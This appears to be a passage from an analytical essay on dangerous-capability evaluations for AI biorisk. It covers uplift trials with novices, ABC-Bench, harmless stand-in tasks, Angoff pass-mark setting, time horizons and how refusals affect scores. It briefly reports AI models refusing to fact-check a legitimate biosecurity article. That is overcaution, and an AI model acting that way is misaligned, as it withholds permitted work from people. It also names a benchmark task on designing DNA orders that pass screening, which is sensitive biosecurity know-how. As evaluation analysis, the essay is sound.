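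To find out whether test scores predict how much a model helps people, researchers would have to run the same trial with several models and see whether the higher-scoring ones helped more. A trial of one model can't show this, even if it is well controlled. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, so their trial doesn't allow this comparison either.

Anthropic's protocol trials come closest to answering this question. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged fewer critical failures than those using Claude Opus 4.6 (4.3 against 6.6), and Mythos Preview also scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test (57% against 48%). But biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6. The groups had only 10 to 12 people, so that difference could easily be noise. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days rather than three to use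 its 16 hours.

### ABC-Bench and its laboratory check

A program can replace the graders if the task is to produce a design or working code. SecureBio's ABC-Bench, published in June 2026, has three such tasks. Liu and colleagues compared eight AI models with biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

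| Task | Biologists' average score (standard error) | Range of models' average scores | Checked in a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence | 0.33 (0.12), 12 people | 0.70 to 1.00 | No |
| Design DNA orders that pass suppliers' safety screening | 0.22 (0.07), 13 people | 0.39 to 0.78, excluding four models that refused all or nearly all attempts | No |
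| Write code for a laboratory robot to join DNA | 0.20 (0.09), 9 people | 0.51 to 1.00 | Yes, 3 successes in 3 attempts |

The biologists' low scores probably understate their ability. Many would normally use a dedicated design program for the DNA tasks, but ABC-Bench required them to write code, and some made programming errors. A model may therefore outscore these biologists partly because it is better at programming. Liu and colleagues think the biologists might also have done better with early feedback on their work.

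The robot check is real criterion evidence, because its result depended on whether the DNA had the right sequence. But it covers only one routine procedure with a commercial kit, and the human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, the same limit as for a unanimous panel of three. The check also tested a model with a person's help, while the benchmark scored the model alone.

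The screening task has had no such check. In its September card, Anthropic says it intends to stop using the task because a high score may not mean that the DNA would work biologically. It says the scoring program can reject designs that might be valid and accept others that would not produce a working virus.

### Why did AI help so much more on tests?

The two large trials, Zhang et al. and Hong et al., both used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, so the difference between them isn't due to one trial using stronger models. Four other explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

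The novices in the laboratory may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model could hardly judge the health of their cells without one. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, but the models still often did better on their own than when participants used them.

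Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users succeeded more often at cell culture, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the comparison is weak because people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

Another possibility is that novices lacked the manual skill to carry out good advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

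However, the results by task don't fit this explanation very well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI helped most clearly there. AI was least useful in cloning, where the models gave wrong information, and better manual skills would not have corrected a wrong DNA sequence.

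The trial may also have been too small. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Reliably detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 250 people per group.

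Specialists' optimism about beginners had therefore weakened the trial meant to check specialists' tests. Having too few participants can explain why Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but probably not why their estimate was so much smaller than Zhang and colleagues', because even the upper end of the pooled interval is below a 3.5-fold gain.

Finally, the written tests may measure the wrong thing. Like the question about the gel, they often supply facts that a novice in a laboratory would have to notice. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on tests of cloning, but the models made frequent mistakes in a simplified cloning task. This is the most direct evidence in any of the trials that good test scores don't always carry over to practical work. It isn't conclusive, because the novices may have given the models too little information.

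To separate these explanations, researchers could ask experienced molecular biologists to do the cloning task with the same models. If the models gave them the right sequences, the novices had probably been asking the wrong questions. Researchers could also have a skilled technician carry out the plans the novices made with AI. If the technician did much better than the novices had, that would suggest the novices' main problem was manual skill.

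*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that the benefit from AI may depend on what people already know, and that experts could use it to work in neighbouring fields. Neither laboratory trial included experienced biologists, so a small effect on novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help experts.

### The limits of harmless tasks

Laboratory trials have to use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five qualities a stand-in needs, and put safety first. The task must stay safe even when participants make mistakes. It should also be hard enough that few people succeed without AI, representative of what an attacker would do, divisible into parts that people can attempt separately, and possible to score objectively.

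These requirements can conflict. The Los Alamos task was safe but too easy, since three of the five people without AI completed it. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task that is both hard and representative would take an immense amount of testing. They suggest starting with a task that fits the threat model and adding obstacles, such as a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. But someone would still have to judge whether a mislabelled sample resembles a problem a real attacker would face.

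The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, hide what they were doing, or use the product of one task in the next. But they could work only four hours a day, could not study at home, and could not ask anyone for help. The trial cannot show whether these differences made participants more or less likely to succeed than an attacker would be, or made AI seem more or less useful.

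A stand-in task can also leave out the stages where AI helps most. The teams that planned attacks with Mythos 5 said it helped least with acquiring and producing an agent. Hong and colleagues' tasks mostly covered production and left out acquisition. If the teams were right, a laboratory trial could correctly find little benefit even though the model helped more at other stages.

Researchers also have to decide how well participants must perform the stand-in task. After the trial, but before learning which group was which, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original because they had given participants so little of one ingredient. That was a reasonable correction for a training exercise, but a trial with a harmless virus can't show whether the new amount corresponds to anything an attacker would need.

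Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security about the study's design. The members could draw on their knowledge of laboratories and attackers, but they had no data on how success with a harmless virus relates to success with a dangerous one. They had to judge how similar work with the two viruses is, much as a panel judges whether a test question is relevant.

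## Can experts set the score that counts as dangerous?

A developer with an excellent test still has to decide which score should cause alarm. In *Setting Passing Scores*, a training module for people who design exams, Cizek (1996) explains the problem using Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is the level of ability that is good enough for some purpose, and the passing score is the point on the test's scale meant to correspond to it. For OpenAI, the performance standard is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and one of the passing scores is 80% on a 60-question test. A panel could approve all 60 questions and still have no reason to prefer 80% to 60% or 95% as the passing score.

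Exam designers have long disputed whether a correct passing score exists. In 1978 the critic Glass called attempts to set standards "blatantly arbitrary" or dependent on arbitrary premises. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law and considers a cut-off defensible if the people who set it followed a rational procedure and can explain it. A cut-off for dangerous capabilities depends partly on a fact, whether a model with that score would help novices succeed more often, and partly on a value judgment about how much extra risk to tolerate.

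### How examiners choose a pass mark

In 1971, Angoff proposed what is now the most widely used method of setting a cut-off question by question. Each judge on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score the judge expects this candidate to get, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the cut-off.

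Suppose three biologists do this for five questions on basic laboratory troubleshooting. Their borderline candidate is a technician who can only just work unsupervised.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the backwards gel) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
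| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| **Expected score** | **3.10** | **2.40** | **3.80** | **3.10** |

The cut-off is 3.1 out of 5, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. If judge B had set it alone, three would have been enough.

Many panels add a second round, in which judges see each other's estimates and can revise their own. In an example from Cizek, 13 judges rated ten questions. Their individual cut-offs ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, but the average moved only from 72.6% to 73.8%.

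In a dangerous capability evaluation, the borderline candidate would be the weakest model that could give a novice meaningful help. Nobody can identify that model, whereas teachers have met many borderline students. Even for school exams, the National Academy of Education doubted in a 1993 report that judges could keep a borderline student in mind, and called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed". Cizek replied that these doubts had not yet received much empirical study.

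### How well do experts judge difficulty?

Researchers can compare the judges' estimates with candidates' actual results. In Impara and Plake (1998), *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, 26 teachers estimated how their own sixth-grade pupils would do on 50 science questions. Their estimates were not very accurate for the whole group, and were less accurate for borderline pupils, on whom the method depends.

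*Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) treats a correlation of 0.6 between judged and real difficulty as typical of published studies. Bramley simulated judges of this quality transferring a cut-off from one 60-mark test to another. They came within one mark of the correct cut-off about half the time and missed it by three marks or more about a quarter of the time. Real judges may do worse, because they tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate that of hard ones, an error the simulation left out. Bramley also cites research in which the results of fewer than ten candidates were a better guide to difficulty than experts' opinions. An AI developer can easily run a test on ten models, so it has little reason to ask experts how hard the questions are for models in general.

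Judges can agree closely with each other and still misjudge the candidates. In *Consistency between inter-institutional panels* (Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues, 2024), panels from two Swedish universities rated 267 questions from licensing exams for foreign-trained dentists. The two panels' ratings correlated at 0.88, and their pass marks were very close (73–75% and 72–74%). But the ratings correlated at only 0.49 and 0.45 with how well candidates did on the questions. These last two correlations cover all candidates, so they don't directly measure how well the panels judged borderline ones.

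Training doesn't remove the differences between judges. In Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten medical school teachers had two hours of training and saw their students' past grades, but the cut-offs they set for the same exam still ranged from 59% to 81%. The average was 69%, with a margin of error of about five points either way. If the 14 specialists whom OpenAI surveyed about some of its newer tests differed as much as these teachers, the margin of error on their average would be about four points.

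Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels and concluded that about 15 judges are enough unless the test is very short. Agreement within a panel explained only 5% of the variation in how close its cut-off came to the true one. They could calculate this because they had set the true cut-off themselves, whereas a real panel has no known true cut-off to compare with its own.

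*Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking judges how important it is for a candidate to know each answer, rather than how difficult the question is. This may suit dangerous capability evaluations better. A total score gives every question the same weight, but a model that can answer the ten questions about an attacker's main bottleneck may be more dangerous than one that can answer 30 others.

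Another method uses real people instead of an imaginary candidate. Examiners give the test to people already known to be competent and to others known not to be, then choose the score that best separates the two groups. For AI, researchers would compare the test scores of models that helped novices in laboratory trials with the scores of models that did not. That would connect the cut-off to real results, but researchers have run far too few trials to do it.

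### Estimating how long a task takes

For AI systems that work on their own, a cut-off may be based on the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls to 50%. Experts' estimates of how long a task takes are easier to check than their estimates of danger, because someone can time a skilled person doing the task.

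Often nobody has timed people on the tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Researchers estimated the rest, sometimes after consulting an expert. Two months later, METR compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the "true" length. So a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. Timing one person was only somewhat better, since 80% of single attempts came within a factor of about three.

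Experts' time estimates are closer to the actual times when averaged over many tasks, but they can still be too low or too high. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial modelling, an experienced finance professional estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task, but the analysts who did the work took more than 18. The analysts had to follow a rubric, which slowed them down. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts in law, banking and consulting estimated an average of 1.70 hours per task for a sample of 96 tasks, which took an average of 1.37 hours.

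These errors affect cut-offs much more than trends. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then really be 9 hours or 46. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In its January update, METR put that doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At those rates, a 2.3-fold error would lead a developer to think a model had crossed the cut-off three and a half to five months too early or too late.

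### Better than the experts

Developers can avoid estimates by giving the test to specialists and using their score as the cut-off. This cut-off can be hard to interpret. For example, according to Ho and Berg, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, although they had internet access and answered questions in their own areas.

The scoring explains part of this low figure, because an expert must judge every statement in a question correctly to get any credit. If a question has six statements and an expert is right about each one 78% of the time, the expert gets all six right only about 22% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% would correspond to being right about 92% of the statements. (Both figures assume that mistakes on different statements are independent.)

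The virologists may have lost marks because the questions are very hard, in which case a model that beats them knows things that many specialists do not. Some answer keys may also be wrong. The virologists may then have lost marks for correct answers, and a model could beat them partly by sharing the question writers' mistakes. But wrong keys probably don't explain most of the gap, because a model that knew the right answers would lose marks on those questions too, and Astra matched the key on 61% of them.

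The virologists may also not have tried very hard. METR found that the people it timed often failed its tasks for irrelevant reasons, and the same could happen on a biology test. If so, a model's higher score shows only that it does better than virologists who rush. At work, the same virologists might spend a week on the problem, ask a colleague and look at the cells again. Developers could check for low effort by paying virologists for correct answers and seeing whether their scores rise.

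The cut-off also depends on whether models are compared with the average specialist, the best one, or a team. Models passed the average long ago, and SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April 2026, higher than every specialist who had taken the test. SecureBio also notes that specialists often answer only some of a test's questions, so the best individual score is partly luck. On another of its tests, the only specialist GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered just two questions.

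Even a perfect baseline would only show how a model compares with specialists, whereas OpenAI's definition of High concerns how much a model helps novices. If a novice needs only a competent technician's advice, which is possible, the danger would begin well below the expert score. If the main obstacle is manual skill, even a model that scores far above the experts might not help enough.

### Five times better than the internet

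A cut-off based on uplift is closer to what developers worry about. Anthropic's fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4 was meant to mark "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg criticised it because the internet group had already scored 25%. In a system card passage they quote, Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Outsiders can't check the fivefold figure without knowing the assumptions in that probabilistic model.

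If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible multiple of the baseline score is 1 divided by the baseline. A baseline of 25% allows at most a fourfold gain, and a baseline of 50% at most a twofold one. A rule that requires a fixed multiple therefore becomes harder to trigger as the comparison group improves, and a developer could make it impossible to trigger by choosing an easier task.

Multiples also don't show how many more people succeed. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, the rate grows fivefold, which means 40 extra successes among 1,000 people. An increase from 20% to 60% is only threefold but adds 400. Developers should report the success rates with and without AI, and a cut-off should be based on how many extra successes would be serious under the threat model.

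Small trials give very imprecise estimates of how many times higher one group scores than another. Suppose two groups of ten people average 25% and 60%, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The gain is 2.4-fold, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.1. A developer with a threefold cut-off could not tell whether the model was above or below it.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

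If an attack requires a skill and a well-made test shows that a model lacks it, the model can't supply that skill. A high score removes this reassurance, but it doesn't show that the model could supply everything else an attacker needs.

An invented example shows the size of the difference. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. It also thinks that 95% of dangerous models would score above the cut-off, but so would 60% of harmless ones. A high score would then raise the chance of danger to only 28%, while a low score would reduce it to 3%.

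This assumes that the developer's testing brought out the model's full capabilities. If a poor prompt or too little time meant that only 50% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones scored above the cut-off, a score below it would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous only to 17%.

Refusals cause the same problem, because the way a developer counts them can determine the result. On SecureBio's test about high-concern human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 65 correctly. Its score is 45% if refusals count as wrong, 69% if they are left out, and 80% if they count as correct, which is OpenAI's rule.

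Leaving refused questions out of the score assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, though they may be the most hazardous ones. Counting them as correct is the safest choice for ruling out danger, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model has the skill. A model may also refuse and still give part of the answer. In one design task, GPT-5.5 typically submitted a partly correct solution after refusing to help.

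### Claude Opus 4 and the models since

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It did not say that Opus 4 could provide such help. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had not reached even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk.

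Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision, though they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. These positions are consistent because Anthropic needed low scores to justify weaker safeguards. It no longer had those scores, so it did not need proof of danger to make the decision.

OpenAI followed the same logic in 2026 when it gave GPT-6 Astra a High rating as a precaution. Once a company has adopted the safeguards, nothing changes if its model passes another test at the same level. Only convincing low scores could justify removing the safeguards, and the strongest models now seldom produce such scores.

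For some newer tests, developers have no cut-off. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Turner quotes it, describes an exercise by Sequitur Research in a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, in a project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI says it does not yet have "an indicative threshold" for a worrying result. Admitting this is more honest than inventing a number. But a developer without a cut-off can decide after seeing any result that it is acceptable, so it should at least write down beforehand what it would do if the model performed strongly.

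### How cautious should the cut-off be?

The case for a low cut-off rests on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. If *M* is the cost of missing a dangerous model and *F* is the cost of restricting a harmless one, a developer should add safeguards when

probability of danger > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards to a safe one, the developer should add safeguards when the probability that the model is dangerous is about 5% or higher. In the earlier example, it would add them after a high score (28%) or a low score from a weak test (17%), but not after a low score from a thorough test (3%). A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore have to test its model thoroughly, which counteracts the incentive to test too little. Adding safeguards is also easier to reverse than a catastrophe, at least in principle.

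Precaution also has drawbacks. Safeguards can block legitimate work, as Turner found when AI models refused to fact-check an article on biosecurity. If a cut-off is so low that every new model exceeds it, developers also can't use it to identify a much more dangerous model. They could reduce both problems by setting several cut-offs, with stronger safeguards at each one, but they would then have to justify more numbers. If no practical test could produce a reassuring result, "provisional" safeguards would become permanent without anyone deciding that they should.

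Virologists can help estimate the probability of danger, but they have no special authority to say how large *M* is compared with *F*. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) describes standard setting as a way to capture the judgements of stakeholders, who here include the researchers whose work a safeguard might block and the public that an attack might kill. Jaeger's method, as Cizek describes it, gives each interested group its own panel and adopts the lowest of the panels' median cut-offs. The lowest cut-off lets more candidates pass a licensing exam, but in a dangerous capability evaluation it favours the public by putting more models under the stricter safeguards. Any group that wanted more protection could lower the cut-off for everyone.
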